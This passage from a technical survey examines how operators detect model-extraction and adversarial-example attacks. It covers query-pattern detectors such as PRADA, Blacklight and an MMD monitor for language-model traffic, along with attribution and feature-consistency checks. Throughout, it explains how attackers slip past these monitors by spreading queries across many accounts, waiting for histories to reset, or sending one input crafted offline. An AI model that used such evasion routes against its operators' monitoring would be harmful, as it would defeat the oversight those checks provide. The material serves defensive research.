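The distillation campaigns are not evidence that anyone copied a model to craft adversarial examples. The agencies list reasoning, coding, writing and customer service among the abilities the companies wanted to copy. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but let their makers sell similar models at a lower price. A company with that aim does not need to make the original model give wrong answers.

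An attacker could use a distilled model to craft adversarial examples. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* lists this use for replicated models in general. Wallace and colleagues roughly doubled their transfer rate by copying Google's translation system, but testing would be needed to show whether distilling a language model has a similar effect.

### Attacks that leave no trace

These cases are on record because the attackers published their exercises or somebody noticed the incident. A successful transfer attack may be neither published nor noticed. If the attacker never queried the target, the operator receives only the finished input. The classifier accepts it as harmless, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

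Even if someone later discovers that the input was malicious, the misclassification may look like an ordinary mistake. Kaspersky's network missed about 40% of malware that nobody had altered to fool it, so one more missed file would hardly attract attention. To show that the attacker had used a shadow model, investigators would probably need the attacker's files, or at least the original version of the malware for comparison.

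The lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that transfer attacks are rare, and it doesn't indicate how many there might be. Operators could learn more by having experts check a random sample of the inputs that a classifier accepts with high confidence, as well as the low-confidence ones. If such attacks are rare, though, the sample would have to be very large to include one.

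## Detection from query patterns

An attacker who copies a model has to query it, and those queries can look unusual as a group even if each one looks harmless. The operator of a hosted model can record every input, the account that sent it, the time it arrived and the model's answer. Most published detectors use only part of this record. For example, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) analyses only the text of the queries, and suggests that a working system could also use timestamps, account data and answers.

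How much the record reveals depends on what the attacker is doing:

| Attacker's activity | What reaches the operator | What a detector can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a shadow model | Hundreds to millions of varied inputs | An unusual mix of inputs |
| Searching for an adversarial example on the target itself | Often thousands of nearly identical inputs | Close repeats |
| Submitting an input crafted offline | As little as one input | Signs in the input itself |

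Extraction queries have to cover a wide range of inputs, because the attacker wants to learn how the target behaves in general. Queries that search for one adversarial example stay close to a single input. Researchers have therefore mostly built separate detectors for the two kinds of query.

### How PRADA works

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues built to detect model extraction, relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution. They expected the distances between an ordinary customer's inputs to roughly fit this pattern, but not those between an attacker's, because an attacker makes artificial inputs by moving earlier ones a controlled distance.

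PRADA keeps a separate record for each account and processes every new input as follows:

1. The target classifies the input, and PRADA looks up the inputs it has stored from that account in the same class.
2. PRADA computes the distance from the new input to each stored one and records the smallest. For images, this is the straight-line distance between the two sets of pixel values.
3. It stores the new input only if that smallest distance is above a limit for the class. The limit is the average of the distances recorded for the stored inputs, minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down.
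4. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest look normal.
5. If the result is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The test is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are constants based on what a normal sample of that size would look like. W is close to 1 for normal data and lower for anything else.

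### A small example

Suppose an account has sent two inputs, (0, 0) and (3, 4), that the target put in the same class. A third input in that class, (3, 0), is 3 from the first and 4 from the second, so PRADA records the smaller distance, 3.

The table shows ten such distances for each of two accounts, though PRADA would collect more than 100 before running its test. The attacker sends a few real images, then artificial ones, each 2.0 away from an earlier image.

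| Account | Recorded distances | W |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 3.1, 3.9, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 5.6, 6.1, 6.9 | 10.52 / 10.56 = 0.996 |
| Attacker | 4.4, 5.1, 5.6, then 2.0 seven times | 12.96 / 20.05 = 0.65 |

Only the attacker's account triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.96, which Juuti and colleagues used for digits. The repeated distance of 2.0 produces a spike that a bell curve doesn't have, though a single distance of 2.0 would not be suspicious.

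### What PRADA detected and missed

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two extraction attacks from earlier work and two of their own. To measure false alarms, they simulated 30 customers who each sent 6,000 ordinary or random images, and counted the share of 50-query blocks that contained an alarm. The other figures in the table show how many queries the attacker sent before PRADA raised an alarm.

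| Target and threshold | False alarms | Random-pixel attack | Papernot's method | Steps towards random classes | Random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA detected all the attacks that others had published, with no false alarms. It usually caught them soon after the attacker switched from real images to artificial ones, which happened after 100 queries for digits and 430 for traffic signs.

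At the threshold with no false alarms, PRADA missed the attack that used steps towards random classes. The steps were large, and their length happened to resemble the usual distance between two pictures of signs. Of the four attacks in the extraction tests, this one produced the copy of the traffic-sign model whose adversarial examples transferred best.

Raising the threshold to 0.94 fixed this, but the 0.1% false-alarm rate excludes one kind of customer that Juuti and colleagues also simulated, a car that sends 30 pictures of each sign as it approaches. Those pictures form tight clusters, which set off many false alarms at the higher threshold. An operator has to choose the threshold based on how customers use the model.

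*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a more general weakness in PRADA, using attackers who query the target with natural images from another dataset. These attackers don't make artificial inputs, so the distances between their queries can look as normal as those between a customer's. The table gives the chance that a detector rates malicious queries as more suspicious than ordinary ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. The last column is for the detector that Mei and colleagues built.

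| Target's training images | Attacker's images | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 63.0% | 100.0% |
| Clothing | Digits | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 41.8% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 85.5% | 98.8% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 97.5% | 99.8% |

PRADA failed on three of the five targets and did well on flowers. The test doesn't show why, so an operator could not know in advance whether PRADA would work against this kind of attack.

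### Comparing an account with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces VarDetect, a detector designed partly to catch attackers who copy a model by querying it with natural images. VarDetect compares the latest 100 inputs from each account with the target model's training images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and restore it, reduces each input to 32 numbers. Pal and colleagues trained the autoencoder to put the training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they needed no examples of real attacks.

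VarDetect then measures how far apart the two sets of images are with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A formula called a kernel scores the similarity of any two images, in its simplest form from 0 to 1. The squared MMD is

(average similarity within the account's inputs) + (average similarity within the training images) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and the account's inputs are indistinguishable from the training images. If the account's inputs average 0.8 in similarity to each other but only 0.1 to the training images, and the training images' average stays at 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. VarDetect raises an alarm when the MMD passes a threshold.

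Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three image classifiers, for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. The attackers sent random pixels, altered versions of real images, or unrelated photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect separated all the attackers from ordinary customers, including customers who sent images from classes the target had not been trained on, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. At 0.25, it also raised alarms for customers who sent images from unfamiliar classes on two of the three tasks.

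Pal and colleagues then blocked attackers as soon as they passed the stricter threshold of 0.25. The table compares copies made with up to 100,000 queries, with and without blocking.

| Target | Attacker's images | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Altered real images | 84.7% → 75.5% | 68.7% → 63.1% |
| Clothing | Unrelated photographs | 81.1% → 12.2% | 78.7% → 55.8% |
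| Traffic signs | Altered real images | 90.4% → 54.1% | 80.8% → 68.5% |
| Traffic signs | Unrelated photographs | 94.0% → 6.7% | 94.6% → 37.9% |
| House numbers | Altered real images | 71.1% → 41.4% | 82.3% → 53.5% |
| House numbers | Unrelated photographs | 92.6% → 15.7% | 91.3% → 26.9% |

Without blocking, unrelated photographs gave the highest transfer rate on all three targets. PRADA's weakness against natural images is therefore serious for operators worried about adversarial examples as well as those worried about model theft.

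Blocking lowered both accuracy and transfer in every case, but it lowered accuracy much more. One blocked copy of the clothing model was right 12.2% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten classes, but 55.8% of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. A random-noise control would show how many of those successes depended on the copy. Even without one, an operator can't assume that ruining a copy's accuracy makes it harmless.

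Blocking was least effective against attackers who altered real images, probably because they started with unaltered images and collected useful answers before the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rose.

D-ADD also compares an account with the training data, but it uses the target's own internal features instead of a separate autoencoder. It keeps each account's most recent inputs (16 or 32 in the detection tests), groups them by predicted class, and compares the average and spread of each group's features with those of the training images in that class. If the total difference is too large, the system returns a random label, which corrupts the attacker's training data. Mei and colleagues also tested ordinary customers whose images came from a different source than the training data, such as digits from US mail. The detector still ranked malicious queries as more suspicious at least 98.9% of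 the time.

VarDetect and D-ADD both rely on the assumption that an attacker's images resemble the training data less than a customer's do. Mei and colleagues argue that an attacker with plenty of matching data would not need to extract the model. That is reasonable for theft, but in a transfer attack, such an attacker could train a shadow model on the matching data and avoid the detector.

### SEAT and similar pairs

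SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, detects extraction by looking for pairs of similar queries. Many extraction methods create such pairs because they make new inputs by slightly changing old ones. SEAT judges similarity with an encoder that gives similar images similar lists of numbers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that SEAT uses adversarial training for the encoder, which should make it harder to disguise a match with small changes. *FDINet* (2023) sets up SEAT for comparison by fine-tuning the protected model as the encoder and choosing a threshold that gives few false alarms.

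*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) reports that SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. That would stop a casual attacker, but the distillation campaigns against Claude used thousands of accounts.

### Language-model traffic

Detectors designed for images may not work on text. When Liu and colleagues tested the original PRADA on queries to language models, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT did no better at telling them apart, flagging 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of attackers.

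A detector published in June 2026 converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, then uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a window of 1,500 queries with past traffic that the operator trusts. The operator needs no examples of attacks. To set the threshold, they compare samples of ordinary traffic with each other and take the value that 95% of those comparisons stay below.

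A window can hold queries from one account or from many. Liu and colleagues therefore tested windows that mixed extraction queries with ordinary ones, using 14 pairings of the two. They adapted PRADA and SEAT to the same set-up. The top row of the table gives false alarms, and the other rows give the share of windows detected.

| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Adapted PRADA | Adapted SEAT |
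|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% | 64.5% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 58.2% | 93.2% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 77.8% | 100.0% |

Detection depends heavily on window size. In a test on five of the pairings, with the attacker sending 5% of the queries, the MMD detector caught the attacker 74.4% of the time in windows of 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% of the time in windows of 100. An alarm applies to the whole window, so in mixed traffic the operator still has to find out which accounts caused it.

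An operator would probably get worse results than these in practice. In most pairings the ordinary queries came from one narrow source, such as film reviews, while the attacker's came from another, such as Wikipedia. A general chatbot receives queries on many subjects, and the mix changes over time. The detector also depends on clean reference traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

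### Detecting repeated search

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example directly on the target sends long runs of nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for these runs. An encoder converts each of an account's queries into a list of 256 numbers, which the detector saves. The encoder is trained to produce similar lists for an image and for shifted, rotated or brightened versions of it, because comparing pixels directly would treat those versions as very different.

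For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if a customer sent them in random order.

They tested two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. One attack estimated the target's gradient from many nearby queries, and the other moved along the decision boundary. Both eventually found an adversarial example every time, so the detector's value lies in the cost it adds:

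| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary following | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered a detection about every 51 queries, which is almost as fast as this detector can work, since it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, a single adversarial example takes hundreds or thousands of accounts.

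An attacker who has enough accounts can simply carry on, because each new account starts with an empty history. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, addressed this by comparing each query with recent queries from every account. Comparing whole images would be far too slow. By their measurements, it took 23 minutes to compare one photograph with a million others. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which it makes in four steps:

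1. It rounds every colour value to coarse steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lines up the values and cuts them into overlapping segments, usually of 20 values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 segments.
3. It converts each segment into a code with a one-way hash function and a secret value. Nobody can easily work back from the code to the image or predict the code for a new image.
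4. It sorts the codes and keeps 50 from one end of the list as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with an earlier one. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so slightly different versions of an image have nearly the same fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, after an average of 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the boundary-following attack. When Blacklight rejected each flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

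On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also compared Blacklight with the detector by Chen and colleagues. Blacklight flagged 68.8% to 99.6% of an attack's queries, depending on the attack method, while the older detector flagged at most 1.8%. Persistent attackers succeeded against the older detector 78% to 100% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, which clears its history after every alarm and so can't flag more than about one query in 50. It was designed to make attackers lose accounts, but Li and colleagues assumed that accounts cost nothing.

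Neither test included extraction. Li and colleagues leave shadow-model attacks to other defences, even when the attacker trains the shadow model on the target's outputs.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Every detector described here has a threshold, and adjusting it to catch more attacks means flagging more legitimate customers. When Li and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image, Blacklight detected the boundary-following attack only 75% of the time. Requiring 15 shared codes instead of 25 restored detection to 100%, but the false alarm rate rose from zero to 0.74%.

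Hooda and colleagues proved that detectors of repeated search cannot fully escape this trade-off. Their simplest model has inputs with d features. The detector rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one exactly. Ordinary inputs lie near whole numbers, far enough apart that they rarely match. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to an input. If the false-alarm rate is α, the detection rate is at most

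1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − α),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With one feature, the limits are:

| Noise β | False-alarm rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 44.5% |

Tolerating more false alarms raises the limit, but the attacker's noise has a larger effect.

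For inputs with many features, the formula gives a valid upper limit on the detection rate, but the limit is higher than it needs to be. The formula is based on counting an attack query as missed only when the noise moves every feature to a different whole number, although moving one feature is enough to prevent a match. With ten features, a noise level of 0.25 and no false alarms, the formula gives a limit of almost 100%, while the true limit in this model is about 63%.

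A more general theorem covers any detector whose features roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Its limit falls well below 100% only when the noise is at least about as large as the average distance between two ordinary inputs. Real attacks make much smaller changes. Li and colleagues found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. The theorem therefore proves that a trade-off exists but gives little indication of how severe it is for current attacks.

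Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints used by two image detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, mostly on samples of a million images. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and noisier queries made this trade-off worse. Noise also weakened the attack, because gradients estimated from noisier queries raised the target's loss by less.

Attackers who know how a detector works can usually lower its detection rate at the price of more queries.

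Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because PRADA's applies to blocks of 50 queries, the language-model detector's to windows of 1,500, and Blacklight's to single images. At a given false-alarm rate, a larger share of an operator's alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

### Storage, accounts and privacy

Most services need little storage to keep their queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that PRADA needs 1 to 30 MB for a customer who sends 6,000 images. D-ADD needs 64 KB per account when it stores 64 inputs, and it adds less than 5 milliseconds to each answer. Blacklight needs about 2 GB for a million fingerprints. At Blacklight's rate, a service the size of Gmail's scanner would need hundreds of terabytes for each week of query history.

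Operators can save space by deleting old records, but an attacker could then wait for each deletion before continuing. Li and colleagues calculated that if Blacklight reset daily, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years.

Spreading queries over many accounts is a bigger problem for detectors that examine one account at a time, as PRADA, VarDetect and D-ADD do. PRADA doesn't test an account until it has recorded more than 100 distances. Zhao and colleagues copied Clarifai's content-moderation model with 960 queries, so ten accounts could have sent 96 each without PRADA testing any of them. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts will defeat PRADA.

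A shared record like Blacklight's solves this problem, but it also lets anyone check whether another customer has sent a particular picture. If the system rejects a picture when it is uploaded, somebody has probably uploaded the same one before. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They tested 1,000 images that simulated customers had sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent, and identified all 2,000 correctly. Hashing the images doesn't help, because the rejection still reveals the match.

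The person must already have the picture, or one very close to it, so they can use the leak to confirm a suspicion but not to discover unknown images. That could still do harm, for example if the picture is a medical scan or a confidential document. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that extraction detectors would have a similar leak if they pooled queries from all accounts. They suggest that an operator could reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, but they did not test this.

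If two customers innocently upload the same popular picture, Blacklight will reject the second upload. Standard image datasets contain few duplicates, so its false-alarm rate of less than 0.1% on them probably understates how often this would happen on a public service.

### When there are no queries to detect

When an attacker builds a shadow model without querying the target, the operator has no extraction queries to examine and no search for adversarial examples to interrupt. Chen and colleagues write that their method "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", and this limit applies to any detector that relies on a series of queries.

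Detecting extraction can still make an attack less effective, since extraction roughly doubled the transfer rate when Wallace et al. attacked Google's translation system. But their attack sometimes worked without extraction, so even a perfect extraction detector would leave an attacker with a weaker option. Chen et al. and Li et al. both recommend combining their detectors with adversarial training on examples crafted using other models.

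The attacker still has to send the finished input to the operator, but this can take a single query, possibly from a new account. Blacklight would easily spot dozens of versions of the same fake portrait, but it can't flag one version unless its records already contain a similar image. PRADA needs more than 100 distances before it runs its test, and the detector by Chen and colleagues needs 50 earlier queries. With a single query, the operator can examine only the input and the model's response to it.

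## Detection by feature-proportionality checks

An operator can check whether an input and the model's response fit together, even with only one such pair. For example, a loan application that barely differs from an earlier one should usually get the same answer, and the income on it should be consistent with the other figures.

"Feature-proportionality check" is an umbrella term for tests of this kind. Researchers publish them under other names, such as runtime robustness monitoring, attribution-based detection and tabular anomaly detection. The checks take four main forms:

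| What the check compares | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| An input with similar earlier inputs | Close inputs get very different outputs |
| The features' contributions to one output | The contributions have an unusual spread or size |
| The production model with a simpler model | The two models disagree |
| The features with each other | A usual relation between features breaks down |

### Similar inputs with different outputs

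Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe a monitor that stores every input a deployed model receives, along with the model's output. It raises an alarm when a new input x is close to an earlier input x′ but their outputs are far apart:

distance(x, x′) ≤ r and distance(f(x), f(x′)) > t.

The operator chooses the radius r and the tolerance t. One could instead compute the ratio of the output change to the input change and flag high values. Every pair that the monitor flags has a ratio above t/r, but some pairs with high ratios pass. With r = 0.10 and t = 0.30, t/r is 3, and all three pairs in this table exceed it:

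| Distance between inputs | Change in output | Ratio | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.52 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | No |

The monitor ignores the second pair because the output hardly changed, and the third because the inputs are too far apart.

Gupta and colleagues tested a weak and a strong classifier on each of three image datasets, using streams that included deliberately altered images. The violation rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.948 for the weak classifier and 0.196 for the strong one. On ImageNet, the rates were 0.767 and 0.186. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier usually loses almost all its accuracy under attack. The monitor finds every pair that breaks its rule, so the rates measure how fragile the classifiers are and are weak evidence of how well the monitor would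 detect attacks in practice.

The main weakness of a feature-proportionality check is that it needs a close neighbour of the input in the log, usually the unaltered original. A transfer attacker has no reason to submit the original, so the check misses largely the same attacks as detectors that rely on query logs. It could still help when the attacker starts from something the operator has already seen, such as widely circulated spam. Gupta and colleagues plan a spam-filter monitor that would compare the meanings of messages.

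An attacker can also move the input beyond the radius. When Gupta and colleagues compared images by meaning and corrupted them more severely, the violation rate mostly fell, probably because the corrupted images no longer counted as similar to the originals.

Ordinary inputs can also break the rule, because two of them may lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Gupta and colleagues also monitored models that make decisions about people, using real records and no attacks. For one standard model, the violation rate was 2.9% on German credit data, 23.2% on census data and 55.4% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Those violations may point to unfair treatment, but an operator looking for attacks would have to count them as false alarms.

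### How attribution is spread

In *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an early detector based on attributions, a pixel's attribution is the drop in the predicted class's probability when that pixel is set to zero:

φᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with feature i set to zero),

where c is the predicted class. If the model is 90% confident that a picture shows a cat, and hiding one pixel lowers this to 87%, the pixel's attribution is 0.03.

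Yang and colleagues noticed that attributions vary more from pixel to pixel in adversarial images. They measure this with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the attributions. They argue that this happens because attacks tend to move images into unstable regions, where small changes have large effects.

The simple version works poorly on adversarial images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in the middle layers, and uses logistic regression to combine the measurements. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 ordinary images, and tested it on another 1,000 of each. The table gives results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the model. The ranking score is the chance that the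 detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one.

| Images and network | Ranking score | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.5% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 97.7% | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 96.7% | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 95.8% | 7% | 66% | 88% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector misses 14% of the attacks on one network and 93% on another, even though all four ranking scores look excellent. The ranking score averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

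Yang and colleagues also report that ML-LOO can "transfer", meaning that a detector trained on one attack can detect another. They did not test adversarial examples crafted on a separate shadow model. The method is also slow on large images because it runs the model once for every feature, which takes 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) describes a method that uses attributions to rank the pixels supporting the predicted label, then masks them from the highest-ranked down until the label changes. Ordinary images usually kept their labels through more masking than adversarial ones did. The difference was clearest for printable patches, which concentrate the evidence for the wrong label in a small area.

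Attackers can also target the attributions. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to an image altered its attributions but not its label. They conclude that an attacker can fool the classifier and the attribution method separately, although fooling both at once should be harder.

### Comparing attributions within a class

A feature's contribution may be normal for one class and strange for another. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, use this in a check for tables of data. They compute attributions with SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the features. For each class and feature, they record the smallest and largest attribution among ordinary training rows. If the model assigns a new row to class c, the check flags the row when

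φᵢ < min_c(φᵢ) or φᵢ > max_c(φᵢ)

for at least one feature i.

Suppose that among ordinary loan applications, income contributes between +0.05 and +0.40 to the score of those approved, and between −0.45 and +0.10 to the score of those rejected. An altered application is approved with an income contribution of −0.20. A check against the overall range of −0.45 to +0.40 would miss it, but a check against the range for approved loans would flag it.

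Itzhakev and colleagues tested the check on transferred inputs, which few studies of such detectors do. They trained a neural network as the shadow model, using separate rows from the same source as the target's training data, and submitted each altered row to the target once. The targets were four kinds of decision-tree model. They used five versions of the attack, one that changed features at random and four that selected them by estimated importance, which gave 20 combinations of target and attack per dataset. The detection rates cover only rows that fooled both the shadow model and the target.

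| Dataset | Transfer rate, among rows that fooled the shadow model | Median share flagged | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 3–87% | 76% | 22–100% |
| Intensive-care patients | 9–55% | 4% | 0–22% |
| Video transmissions | 73–75% | 2% | 0–90% |

The check flagged most transferred inputs on the Twitter data, but in a typical combination on the other two datasets it flagged very few. Some of the high rates are based on very little data. For example, one 100% result on the Twitter data comes from an attack that fooled the target on about five of 182 users.

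Comparing inputs with ordinary rows from the same class usually detected more adversarial inputs than comparing them with all ordinary rows. In one test on video transmissions, detection rose from 0% to 79%. But in 9 of the 84 published comparisons, which include attacks by repeated query, the class-specific check detected fewer. This is impossible under the stated rule, because any value outside the overall range is also outside the range for each class. The researchers must have calculated at least some of the figures differently.

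Itzhakev and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate alongside the SHAP results, which is a more serious gap. If n ordinary rows set the range for a feature, a new ordinary row has a roughly 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside it. The Twitter data has 115 features but only about 408 distinct hateful users in the training set, so a new hateful user would fall outside the range on about 115 × 2/409 = 0.56 features on average. The share of such users flagged could be well below 56%, because one unusual user may fall outside several ranges and tree models often give many rows the same attribution. Still, false alarms could explain part of the high detection rate on this dataset.

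### Disagreement with a simple model

Some simple models compute a weighted sum of the features,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

so a given change in a feature always has the same effect on the score. If a small change makes a neural network switch from one confident answer to another while the weighted sum barely moves, the network's response looks out of proportion.

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, tested a detector based on such disagreements. The defender trains simple models to imitate the production network's answers. Some of these, such as logistic regression, are based on weighted sums, but the researchers also used decision trees and other methods. One version of the detector adds up the differences between the probabilities that the two models give to each class:

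d = |f₁(x) − g₁(x)| + |f₂(x) − g₂(x)| + …,

where f is the network and g is the simple model. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and the simple model gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, then d = 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.40. The maximum is 2. The detector raises an alarm when d passes a threshold, and several simple models can vote.

Feldsar and colleagues set the thresholds to give about 5% false alarms on the training data. On new images, the distance check gave these results:

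| Images | False alarms | Adversarial examples detected, all attacks | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.8% | 92.0% | 85.8% |
| Clothing | 5.6% | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.9% | 87.9% | 68.5% |

The overall detection rates are inflated because many of the attacks used very large budgets, from 0.1 to 0.3 of the brightness range (about 26/255 to 77/255), compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On photographs, the detector caught nearly every large-budget attack but missed almost a third of the subtler Carlini–Wagner examples. Combining two of the paper's other checks, one on the predicted labels and one on the models' confidence, raised detection of Carlini–Wagner examples to 84.7%, with 4.7% false alarms.

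The researchers also used other examples from the same attacks to choose the best combination of simple models. They note that this gives an upper limit on performance, since a real defender may not know which attack to expect.

The check works only if the attack fools one model and not the other, which is doubtful for transferred inputs. An input that has already fooled both a shadow model and the target may well fool a third model. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, attackers used logistic regression itself to craft inputs that fooled commercial digit classifiers. Feldsar and colleagues crafted their attacks directly on the protected network, so their results do not show how much transfer weakens the check.

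The simple models were too inaccurate on photographs when they worked from pixels, so the researchers gave them the network's internal features instead. As a result, an attack that distorts those features also distorts the simple models' input. Feldsar and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and trains a similar detector on other data. They report that detection worked about as well as against an ordinary attack, as long as the attacker could not see the actual detector.

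### Outsized changes between network layers

A neural network processes an input in layers, so a defender can look for a disproportionate change inside the model as well as at its output. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) assume that an attack barely changes most layers' outputs and causes large shifts at only a few. Their detector trains only on ordinary images and combines two tests.

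In the recovery test, small networks try to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last layer before the classification step. They learn to do this on ordinary images, so an unusual jump between layers causes a large error. The score is

(log m − H) × log(average error),

where m is the number of layers and H is the entropy of the errors, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With four layers and equal errors, H is log 4 and the first factor is zero. If almost all the error is at one layer, the first factor is close to log 4, or about 1.39. A high score therefore requires errors that are both large and concentrated.

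The output test is closer to a literal proportionality check. It transforms the image slightly and divides the change in the output by the average change in the internal features. Suppose a transformation changes the features of two images by 2.0 each. The model's confidence in its original label is 95% for the first transformed image and 40% for the second. With two classes, the detector measures the output changes as 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which gives ratios of 0.0025 and 0.36. The second output changes much more than the first for the same change in features. The full score also gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

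On CIFAR-10, the combined detector's ranking scores ranged from 96% to nearly 100% against five attacks. On ImageNet, it scored 97.6% and 99.99% against two gradient attacks but 91.2% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The added networks have 2.6 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the small CIFAR-10 classifier they protect. Other detectors in the comparison needed far more parameters.

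An attacker who knows about the detector can often avoid it. Yun and colleagues tested an attack that tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. At a 5% false alarm rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the system withstood the attack on 33.7% of images. Allowing a 50% false alarm rate raised this to 80.8%, but few operators could reject half of their ordinary inputs. They acknowledge that attacks affecting many layers as well as the output might weaken the detector. They tested only convolutional networks.

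A transfer attacker cannot see the target's internal layers, so evading this detector should be harder for them than for the attacker in that test. They might still build a similar detector around their shadow model and find examples that evade both detectors. Yun and colleagues did not test this, and their attacks, like those of Yang and Feldsar, used the protected model itself.

### Relations among the features

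The simplest checks ignore the model's output and ask whether the features fit together. In the earlier example of a target that reads only the first of two always-equal features, the operator could raise an alarm whenever the features differ noticeably. Starting from the record (0.5, 0.5), the three attacks would look like this:

| Model the attacker uses | Altered record | Difference between features | Alarm | Target's label |
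|---|---|---|---|---|
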